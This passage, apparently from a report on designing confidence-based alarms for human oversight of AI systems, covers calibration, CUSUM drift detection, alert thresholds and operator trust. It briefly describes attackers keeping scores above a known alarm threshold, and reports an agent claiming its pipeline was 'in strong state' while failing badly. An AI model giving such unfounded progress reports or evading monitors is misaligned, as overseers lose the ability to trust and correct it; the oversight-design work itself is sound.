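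Correcting a model's confidence scores makes a threshold easier to set. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), one classifier's scores all lay between 0.15 and 0.65, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.515. Small changes to the threshold greatly changed the number of outputs accepted. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.040 and spread the scores over the whole range from 0 to 1.

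### Why a calibrated model can still rank its errors poorly

An alarm works only if wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than right ones. Calibration does not guarantee this. The hypothetical model above is right 70.5% of the time. If it gave every output a score of 0.705, its calibration error would be zero, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct outputs.

The usual corrections to confidence scores don't help when a wrong output scores higher than a right one. Rabanser and Papernot show that these corrections rescale the scores but rarely change their order. If a wrong output scores 0.95 and a right one 0.90, a correction may lower these to 0.80 and 0.72, and an alarm triggered by low confidence will still flag the right output first. Changing the order requires new information, for example from several models or from richer features of the input.

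A risk-coverage curve shows how well confidence scores rank errors. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the share of outputs that the system accepts without help, and selective risk as the average loss on those outputs, which here is the error rate. At full coverage, the risk is the model's ordinary error rate. As the confidence threshold rises, the least confident outputs go to a person, coverage falls, and the risk should fall too. With a perfect ranking, a model that is right 80% of the time would make no errors at any coverage up to 80%. At 90% coverage, its error rate would be about 11%, because 10 of every 90 accepted outputs would be wrong.

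Three of Hu's models show how far apart calibration and ranking can be.

| Model | ECE | Error rate at 100% coverage | Error rate at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

Qwen, OLMo and Gemma are each right more than half the time, so a perfect ranking by confidence would put all of a model's errors in the less confident half of its decisions. Qwen and OLMo are equally well calibrated, but a person who reviewed that half would see about 84% of Qwen's errors and only 62% of OLMo's. Reviewing a random half would catch 50%. Gemma is worse calibrated than OLMo, but its confidence separates errors from correct decisions better.

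Hu treats the Qwen result as only indicative because it comes from a single run at mixed numerical precision. Half of the test items were harmful, a much higher share than most moderators see, and all three models are small by 2026 standards. The error rates may not apply to other systems, but a buyer should still ask for a risk-coverage curve as well as a calibration error.

### Detecting a fall in confidence

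Many supervised systems produce a stream of outputs, and a single low confidence score in a stream often means little. The table shows the scores of a hypothetical driving system that reports its confidence once a second. The score is usually about 0.90, and a lasting fall begins at second 6.

| Second | Score | Smoothed score | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.903 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.899 | 0 |
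| 3 | 0.74 | 0.851 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.872 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.880 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.862 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.838 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.829 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.809 | 0.23: alarm |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.824 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.814 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.834 | 0.03 |

An alarm that sounded whenever the raw score was below 0.80 would go off four times, at seconds 3, 7, 9 and 11. A single dip would trigger the first.

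Smoothing the confidence score removes the dip. Each smoothed score is 70% of the previous smoothed score plus 30% of the new reading, starting from 0.90. With a threshold of 0.82, the alarm first sounds at second 9. It would then stop at second 10, start again at second 11 and stop at second 12. Separate thresholds for starting and stopping the alarm prevent this switching, as they do in adaptive automation. If the alarm starts below 0.82 and stops only above 0.87, it stays on from second 9.

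The other method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. It adds up how far the scores fall short of a reference value:

*S* now = the larger of 0 and (*S* before + reference value − new score)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a limit, here 0.20. The reference value is 0.85, halfway between the usual score of 0.90 and the level of 0.80 that the designer wants to detect. After each alarm, *S* returns to zero so that the test can detect another fall. In this example, CUSUM and the smoothed score both trigger the alarm at second 9, but CUSUM is better at finding small, lasting falls. If confidence settled at 0.83, the smoothed score would also settle there and never cross 0.82. CUSUM would add 0.02 to *S* each second and trigger the alarm after ten seconds.

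The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, lists three main ways to choose the settings. One uses the average number of readings before an alarm, which should be high when nothing has changed and low after a real shift. JMP, another statistics package, can start the sum above zero, so the alarm comes sooner if something is already wrong when monitoring begins. An operator could use this after restarting a system that has just failed.

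According to *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), the time it takes to detect a fall is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect. A simulation in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) fits this pattern. CUSUM took 931 steps to detect a change that affected 4% of inputs and 88 steps when it affected 12%.

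In the same work, when the scores contained more extreme values than expected, one run gave false alarms almost all the time, while another run of nominally the same experiment hardly changed. The researchers could not reconcile the two results and do not claim that CUSUM is robust. Designers should therefore choose the settings using scores from the workplace itself, and they may need more than one setting. The detector in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adjusts its threshold to whichever of several patterns the signal is following. It found unfamiliar situations sooner than a detector with one global setting, with no more false alarms.

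CUSUM can also run over weeks or months. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes using it on radiology images to detect gradual changes in the data. Such an alarm alerts a manager that the model needs checking, and nobody has to respond within seconds.

### Whether the alarm comes early enough

An alarm is useful only if the operator can still act on it. The time available runs from the start of the problem to the last moment at which an intervention would work. Detection takes up part of that time, and the operator needs the rest to notice the alarm, understand it and respond. In Tempe, 3.6 seconds passed between the first radar detection and the last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car. A detector that took three seconds, like the one in the table, would have left the operator 0.6 seconds. Designers should measure how long their own operators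 need and subtract that from the time available to find the longest detection delay they can accept.

Language models show how hard early detection can be. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how many tokens pass between the start of a made-up passage and the alarm, using 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained such passages. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the passages they caught, and a simpler one took 31. But every detector caught fewer than a third of the passages. With the misses included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

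Itkin also calculated the shortest possible delay. If each token after the change provides *D* units of evidence on average, and the detector may give only one false alarm per γ tokens, the delay is at least about ln γ ÷ *D*. With γ = 100 and an estimated *D* of 3.5, the minimum is about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were far slower, mainly because their scores captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the signals.

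The made-up passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical passage would be over by the time the alarm sounded. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so even a faultless text would trigger about one false alarm. Itkin is an independent researcher who worked alone and used one data set, but these figures make it doubtful that a person could supervise a model's text word by word with such an alarm.

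Robotics researchers are trying to gain time by predicting failures. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) checks whether a robot's planned actions have become erratic and whether the robot has stopped making progress, but it detects failures only as they occur. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, and they report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. Such a monitor could give an operator time to stop the action if the robot waits before acting.

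### Errors made with high confidence

No threshold or CUSUM setting can detect an error if the score stays high. This happens in three main situations.

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A model can give a known label to something it never saw in training, like the deer in front of the driving system, and nothing in the softmax function keeps the probability low.
- **Drift.** Cameras age, products change and people use new words, but the model and its calibration still reflect the old data. Rabanser and Papernot treat such shifts as a separate source of error that needs its own remedy.
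- **Adversarial inputs.** An attacker can search for small changes to an input that push the probability of a wrong answer towards 1. If the attacker knows the alarm's threshold, staying above it becomes part of the search.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often make confident errors on ordinary work as well. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. After each attempt, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column shows the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.50.

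| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, none of these AUROC values is clearly better than chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard correction called Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Because this correction does not change the ranking, the corrected scores would be accurate on average but still of little use for choosing which pieces of code to check.

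Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs, from an average of 58% to 17%. It fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed. An alarm based on falling confidence would have sounded during nearly every run, and an operator who took a larger fall as a sign of failure would have been misled.

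Comparing models did not solve the problem either, because disagreement reveals an error only when at least one model does not share it. When all three models estimated their chances of success before starting, they agreed about whether the attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

When Kaddour and colleagues instead told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. AUROC rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, but neither increase was statistically significant. AUROC did not rise for GPT. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

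Models released since that experiment can still be overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on command-line tasks before starting. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. This is some evidence that stronger models predict their own success more accurately, but a 13-point gap is still large for an operator deciding what to check.

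Agents also express unjustified confidence in the text they write as they work. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" without first running a basic check. Its method was scoring about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was meant to improve on. An operator who skimmed the agent's progress notes would have had no reason to step in.

A confidence-based alarm does not go off when the model is confident but wrong, so an operator can find these errors only by checking some of the outputs that did not trigger it. If 2% of the high-confidence outputs are wrong, 20 random checks have a 33% chance of finding at least one error, and 100 checks have an 87% chance. Random checks are too slow to stop an individual error, but they can show that the confidence scores have become unreliable.

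### Agents that pause to ask a person

Some language-model agents stop and ask for help, so the operator gets a question instead of an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deferral, in which the agent hands the decision to someone else, from clarification, in which it asks for information and then continues. The survey describes a clarification rule under which the agent asks only if it expects the information gained to outweigh the disruption of interrupting.

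Under the best rule for deferral, the agent hands over a case when its own expected loss is greater than the operator's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for an error and 5 for asking. In a hard case, the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong and the operator 28%. The expected loss is 33 points if the agent asks and 30 if it goes ahead, so it should go ahead. In an easier case, the agent has a 15% chance of being wrong and the operator 2%. The expected loss is now 7 points if the agent asks and 15 if it goes ahead, so it should ask, even though it is more confident than in the hard case.

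A simpler approach uses confidence alone. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant for preparing quotes in which a fast model can pass cases to a slower model, and a person is the last stage. Its developers take confidence scores from token probabilities, correct them, and then choose thresholds for a target error rate. They note that stated confidence tends to be too high.

It also helps to know why confidence is low. At every step, the agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) rates the ambiguity of the request separately from its confidence. An ambiguity rating of 0 means the goal specifies everything, and 0.5 means the agent would be guessing at least one of the user's likely preferences. An operator can resolve an ambiguous request with one sentence, but may have to take over a task that is clear but too difficult for the agent.

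An agent may ask for help it doesn't need. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models asked for help even when asking was certain to lower their score. Operators of such a system could spend much of their time on questions that the model would have answered correctly. Before relying on an agent's requests for help, an employer should check how often the agent asks on tasks it can do alone, and how often it fails without asking.

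### Reporting competence at a whole task

Most of the scores described so far concern a single output or step. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is meant to report how well an autonomous system can do a whole task, ideally before it starts. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) divides this competence into five factors.

- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the system has translated the user's wishes into the right goals
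- **Model and data validity:** whether its model of the world is accurate enough
- **Solver quality:** whether its planning method suits the task
- **Expected outcome assessment:** whether its plan is likely to produce acceptable results
- **Historical performance:** how it has done on similar tasks

They have worked out how to compute only solver quality and expected outcomes. For the second of these, the system simulates its plan many times and compares each result with a minimum standard that a person has set. Let *U* be the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting results below it as zero, and let *L* be the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

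outcome score = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score runs from −1, when every result falls short of the standard, to 1, when every result exceeds it. If half of the runs end 25 points above the standard and half end 5 points below, *U* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5 and the score is 0.67.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different risks can produce the same score. A plan that ends 1 point above the standard in 99 runs out of 100, and about 20 points below it in the remaining run, also scores 0.67. An operator might accept one plan and reject another with the same score. The system could show the chance of failure and the worst likely result alongside the score.

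The researchers tested the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. In 10,000 runs on one road network, the vehicle was caught slightly more often than it reached its destination, so the score was negative. The low score reflected the difficulty of the task, because the plan was already the best possible. A dispatcher who saw the score before the trip could delay the delivery, whereas an alarm during the trip might come too late.

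Solver quality compares the system's planning method with a trusted method that is too slow for everyday use. The researchers ran the trusted method on 341 random road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well it would do on new ones. A score of 1 means the system's method is as good as the trusted one, 0 means it is much worse, and 2 means it is much better. On a small network, planners that looked only one to three steps ahead scored far below the trusted method, while those that looked at least six steps ahead roughly matched it. On a larger network, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83 and apparently did better than some that looked further. The researchers suspect that those planners detected enough danger to delay and lost points for it.

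Both scores depend on the system's own model of the world. If that model doesn't include a road closure, the simulated vehicle drives down the closed road, reaches its destination and produces a high score. The model and data validity factor is meant to catch this mistake, but Israelsen and colleagues have not yet implemented it. Until someone does, FaMSeC can warn an operator only about difficulties that the system's model includes.

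## Setting the threshold and limiting the number of alarms

Once a model's confidence scores are calibrated, designers can calculate when an alarm should sound. They need to know how much harm an alert does, how much harm an uncorrected error does, and how often an alerted operator corrects the error.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Call these numbers *c*, *L* and *r*, and let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong. If the alarm stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it sounds, the operator's time costs *c* and the error still gets through with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The alert is cheaper than silence when

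*p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose an alert takes a minute of the operator's time, an uncorrected error does as much harm as 50 lost minutes, and the operator corrects 60% of the errors that trigger an alert. The alarm should then sound whenever the probability of error is above 1 / (0.6 × 50), or about 3.3%, which means confidence below about 96.7%. On average, one in 30 outputs at this threshold is wrong, so 30 alerts take 30 minutes and save 0.6 × 50 = 30 minutes, which breaks even.

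Each kind of error needs its own threshold. With the same *c* and *r*, the threshold is 0.33% for an error ten times as serious and 33% for one a tenth as serious.

The threshold also rises when operators are less likely to correct the error, because an alert wastes time if the error goes uncorrected. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action is typically 1 in 10 in a well-designed system, and 1 in 100 at best. A failure rate of 1 in 10 gives an *r* of 0.9, which would lower the threshold in the example to 2.2%. But HSE's figures are for safety functions in industrial plants, and a plausible wrong answer from a model may be harder to recognise than an overfilled tank, so designers should measure *r* with their own operators.

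Operators may also change a correct output to a wrong one. If they do this after 1% of false alerts, each false alert wastes another half a minute on average, and the threshold rises from 3.3% to about 4.9%.

This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident model keeps the alarm silent when it should sound. It also assumes that the sixtieth alert in an hour burdens the operator no more than the first, which is unrealistic.

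### Why extra alerts cost more

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, Uhack (2010) had 39 people handle alarms in a pipeline simulator. Their performance fell severely when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. An article with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

Researchers at Louisiana State University then tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers at higher alarm rates, for an hour at a time. Two people involved in the research describe the results in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Participants took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms in ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at 30. If each alarm occupied them for that long, doubling the rate increased their work about 2.7 times, from just under five minutes to about 13 minutes in every ten,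 and a queue began to form.

The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. Too many alerts can therefore raise *c* and lower *r* at the same time, and both changes call for a higher threshold.

exida's *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015), a paper from a safety consultancy, describes an extreme case. In 1994, lightning started a fire at a Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales, and operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. They did not respond to an alarm for a high liquid level in a drum in the flare system. The drum overfilled, a pipe ruptured, and 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Many of the 275 alarms may have been justified individually, so a threshold calculated for one alarm at a time would not have prevented the flood.

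### An attention budget

An attention budget limits how many alerts a system can send in a period. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built one into a competition for software agents that run a simulated power grid. Marot works for RTE, France's transmission grid operator.

The agents had to keep the grid running through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. A power line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout. An "opponent" program also disconnected a line about once a day, at random times. Agents could reroute power or change how much each plant produced. When an agent had little confidence in its actions, it was supposed to send the operator an alarm and name which of three areas of the grid was in danger.

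Each alarm used one point from the budget. The budget refilled at 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of three, and an agent needed at least one point to send an alarm. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours for the next.

With an alert budget, sending one alert may prevent a more important one later. If a designer values that lost opportunity at two extra minutes per alert, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 3.3% to 3 / 30, or 10%. The extra time should be close to zero when the budget is full, because any refill beyond the maximum is lost, and high when only one alert is left.

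Marot and colleagues wanted the alarm to come 35 minutes before a failure, so that an operator would have time to study the problem. An alarm was valid if it came more than 10 minutes but no more than an hour ahead. An agent got 100 points for a week without a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid alarm. If there was a blackout after a valid alarm, the score depended on the timing and the area. The paper prints a formula in which the score falls in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, but the scores it reports fit a curve:

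alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((minutes ahead − 35) / 25)²) × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for a wrong one, so an alarm 45 minutes ahead earned 84 points for the right area and 56 for a wrong one. If an agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted. Unnecessary alarms used up the budget but did not directly reduce the score. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the grid's operating cost made up the rest.

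### What the competition entries achieved

The competition attracted 100 participants. The table compares the two best agents.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Best valid alarm named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
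| Overall alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The figures for the right area follow from the reported scores, since eight of the nine valid alarms lost a third of their points. Guessing among three areas would be right about three times in nine. Nine alarms are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that the agents could predict where the failure would start.

The winning agent looked for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The second agent followed rules for responding to overloads and disconnected lines. It could also send an alarm when a trained model's estimate of how appropriate one would be exceeded 70%. This agent used up its alarm budget faster. In one week it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another.

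The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in some 130 simulated days, but only five of its blackouts had a valid alarm. Most of its alarms were therefore not followed by a blackout within the hour, although some may have warned of real dangers that the agent then averted. Three of its blackouts came just 10 minutes after its last alarm. Late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, which agents could not foresee.

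Marot and colleagues tried to give earlier warning by simulating the loss of each vulnerable line. For an agent that took no action to protect the grid, this raised the number of successful alarms from 14 to 21 across 24 scenarios, each a month long. For an agent that used simulation to choose protective actions, the number rose only from 10 to 13. The simple alarm rules could not distinguish the overloads that the more capable agent would fix by itself, so they wasted the alarm budget on them. Designers may therefore have to rebuild an alarm whenever they improve the automation.

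No person received any of these alarms. The study modeled the operator only as a budget that fell by the same amount for every alarm, useful or not, and refilled at the same rate day and night. The results suggest that developers can make agents limit their alarms, but they provide no evidence that 1.5 alarms a day suits a real operator or that a person could prevent a blackout with 35 minutes' warning.

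AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project in which RTE also takes part, treats alarms as one part of a broader exchange between the operator and the AI. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe the project's approach to power grids, railways and air traffic in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. The AI can advise an operator who takes every action, share decisions with the operator, or run simple functions by itself and return control when something fails. The framework calls for estimates of the AI's uncertainty and proposes a single display that organises information by task, so that operators don't have to monitor separate alarms and work out which belong together.

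Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. They say the tool still needs a way to quantify its uncertainty, so operators can compare its plans but get no measure of how far to trust them. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether the new arrangement reduces operators' workload.

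### Limits on alarm rates in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have had numerical limits on alarms for much longer. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) sets out the guide's categories and fills two gaps with its own labels, marked here with an asterisk.

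| Alarms in ten minutes | Normal operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding* | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with* |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
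| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, uses similar values. According to Chemical Processing, it allows one or two alarms per ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period.

The EEMUA guide followed an HSE survey that found an average of about five alarms in ten minutes, so its target was less than a fifth of the rate at plants then. Experimental support for the limit after an upset came later, when Reising and two colleagues analysed videos of operators in simulator training and estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds to handle. Earlier research had suggested that work should fill no more than 80% of a person's time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 allows about one minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

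The pipeline and refinery operators in the Louisiana study needed only 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, so Chemical Processing calls the published limits conservative. But those operators had no other work. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group on human performance, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That is only two or three every ten minutes, so a rate well below ten does not guarantee that operators will respond. They may learn to ignore even infrequent alarms if most turn out to be unimportant.

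Reising and Montgomery also measured alarm rates at 37 operator consoles in plants owned by members of an industry consortium. The median was 1.77 alarms in ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles met the target of less than one. Only two came close to meeting the limit for upsets, and those two may not have had a major upset during the study. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Industry as a whole probably does worse, because the companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles.

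An average alarm rate can hide alarm floods. The third edition of EEMUA 191 therefore separates normal operation from upsets, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA 191* (2014). Plants can measure upsets by averaging the alarm rate in each day's worst ten minutes over a month.

Members of the consortium objected that EEMUA's limits don't account for a plant's size, complexity or level of automation. For the same reason, designers can't simply copy the limits for confidence-based alarms. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, almost a hundred times the power-grid competition's limit of 1.5. At 49 seconds each, 144 process alarms take about two hours. The competition's 1.5 alarms would take about 53 minutes if the operator spent the full 35 minutes studying each one. Designers should therefore start from how long an alert takes to handle and how much time the operator can spare.

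### Filtering alerts with a second check

A two-stage system can remove many false alerts while missing fewer errors than a higher threshold would. A quick first check flags suspicious cases, and a second check that takes more time or resources determines which ones go to the operator.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) gives a hypothetical example with 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain a threat.

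| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to the operator | 590 | 108 |
| Real threats among them | 90 | 88 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 81% |
| Threats missed | 10 | 12 |

The second check produces few false alerts partly because it receives few harmless items. About 1% of the cargo contains a threat, compared with 15% of the items that reach the second check. The second check also runs on only 590 items, so it can take longer over each one. However, it cannot catch the 10 threats that the first check misses, because they never reach it. Designers should therefore set the first threshold low. They can do so because a false alert at this stage uses computing time, not an operator's attention.

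The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. In the example, the second check clears 480 of the 500 harmless items that the first one flagged. If it repeated many of the first check's mistakes and cleared only 250, the operator would receive 338 alerts, and only 26% would be true. This could happen if the same language model did both checks. A second check that uses new information, such as a software test or another sensor, is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

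Cazares also points out that some systems monitor a continuous stream, in which nobody can count the times the alarm was correctly silent. A driving system can go wrong at any moment, so its false-alarm rate depends on whether the analyst divides the drive into seconds or minutes. The number of false alerts per hour avoids this problem and is easier to compare with the operator's available time.

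### A worked design

A hypothetical model produces 600 outputs an hour, of which 12 (2%) are wrong. Its calibrated scores divide the outputs into five groups.

| Probability of error | Outputs per hour | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 480 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 60 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 12 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 4.0 |

As before, we assume that an alert takes one minute, an uncorrected error loses 50 minutes, and an alerted operator has a 60% chance of correcting the error. Without an alarm, the 12 errors per hour result in 600 lost minutes. The next table compares three designs. In the third, the first check uses the 3.3% threshold, and a second check passes on 80% of the real errors and 10% of the false alerts. The table leaves out the computing time for the second check.

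| Design | Alerts per hour | True share | Errors without an alert | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3.3% | 60 | 14% | 3.6 | 408 |
| Threshold of 10% | 20 | 32% | 5.6 | 428 |
| 3.3%, then a second check | 12 | 57% | 5.3 | 410 |

The 3.3% threshold has the lowest calculated cost, but the operator would have to handle an alert every minute without a break. If that pace lowered the share of errors the operator corrects from 60% to below about 55%, the 10% threshold would have a lower cost. The second check produces a fifth as many alerts as the first design at almost the same cost. Its 12 alerts an hour, or two every ten minutes, are at the top of the range EEMUA considers manageable.

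Such a second check may be hard to build. To keep 80% of the errors and only 10% of the false alerts, it would need an AUROC of roughly 0.85 or more. When Kaddour and colleagues told agents to look for bugs in finished code, the best AUROC was 0.64. If no suitable check exists, the 10% threshold is the safer of the other two options, although its 20 alerts an hour still exceed the manageable range.

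The designer then has to allow for bursts of alerts. An attention budget that refilled at exactly 12 alerts an hour would often run out, because some hours bring more alerts than others. A faster refill leaves some slack, while the budget's maximum limits how many alerts can arrive together. The system also needs a safe response for when the budget is empty. In the power-grid competition, the agent could not send the alarm. A system that approves payments could hold the doubtful ones until the operator is free, but a vehicle might have to slow down or stop.

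Even with the second check, the operator corrects only about 4 of the 12 errors each hour. Another 2.4 errors are among the 480 outputs in which the model is most confident, where an operator would have to check 200 outputs on average to find one error. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would trigger an alert for all 600 outputs. If those errors are unacceptable, the employer needs a more accurate model or a safeguard that does not depend on the model's confidence.

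## How operators respond to false, missed and graded alarms

The worked design in the previous section assumed that operators correct 60% of the errors that trigger an alert, no matter how many alerts are false. Real operators adjust to how accurate an alarm has been, and may stop responding when it sounds or stop trusting it when it is silent.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. Meyer first drew the distinction in 2001. An operator complies by dropping other work to look when the alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by leaving the automation alone while the alarm is silent, which frees time for other tasks.

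In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. False alarms lower the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which an operator needs to know when an alert sounds. Misses lower the negative predictive value, the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong, which matters when there is no alert.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested this separation with students in a simulated flight task. Two of their warning aids were each right 60% of the time. One caught every problem but also sounded in 80% of the cases without one. The other never gave a false alarm but caught only 20% of the problems. These rates imply that half of the cases contained a problem, so 100 cases would look like this:

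| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 90 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences that are safe | 100% | 56% |

The students complied less with the aid that was prone to false alarms, as the theory predicts. But they also relied on it less, even though it never missed an event. The aid prone to misses appeared to lower only reliance.

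Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, compared an aid prone to false alarms and an aid prone to misses with no aid. They measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.8 counts as large. The aid prone to false alarms made performance significantly worse on both measures (*d* = −2.2 and −2.4). The aid prone to misses had no significant effect on either (*d* = −1.0 and 0.4).

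False alarms may do more damage than misses because operators are more likely to notice them. An operator who interrupts a task and finds nothing wrong has direct evidence that the alarm was false, but an operator may never discover a miss. Later experiments found that both kinds of error affected both compliance and reliance. According to *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), three studies found that false alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance.

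Mistrust can also spread from one alarm to another. Ruskin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using four diagnostic aids lost trust in all of them when only one was faulty. The effect was weaker with eight aids. Adding an unreliable alarm to a reliable set may therefore make operators respond less to the reliable ones.

Designers usually change false alarms and misses together, by moving the alarm's threshold. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), ran two experiments on this, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alarm helped them find aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the two-level alarm made 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 80 passing aircraft. In the second, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

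When the alarm missed fewer conflicts, the pilots' tracking error was 11% lower, probably because they spent less time checking the traffic display themselves. They were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. The evidence on compliance is mixed. The pilots took about a second longer to respond when tracking was easy, which suggests lower compliance, but a separate analysis of response times to correct two-level alarms suggested higher compliance.

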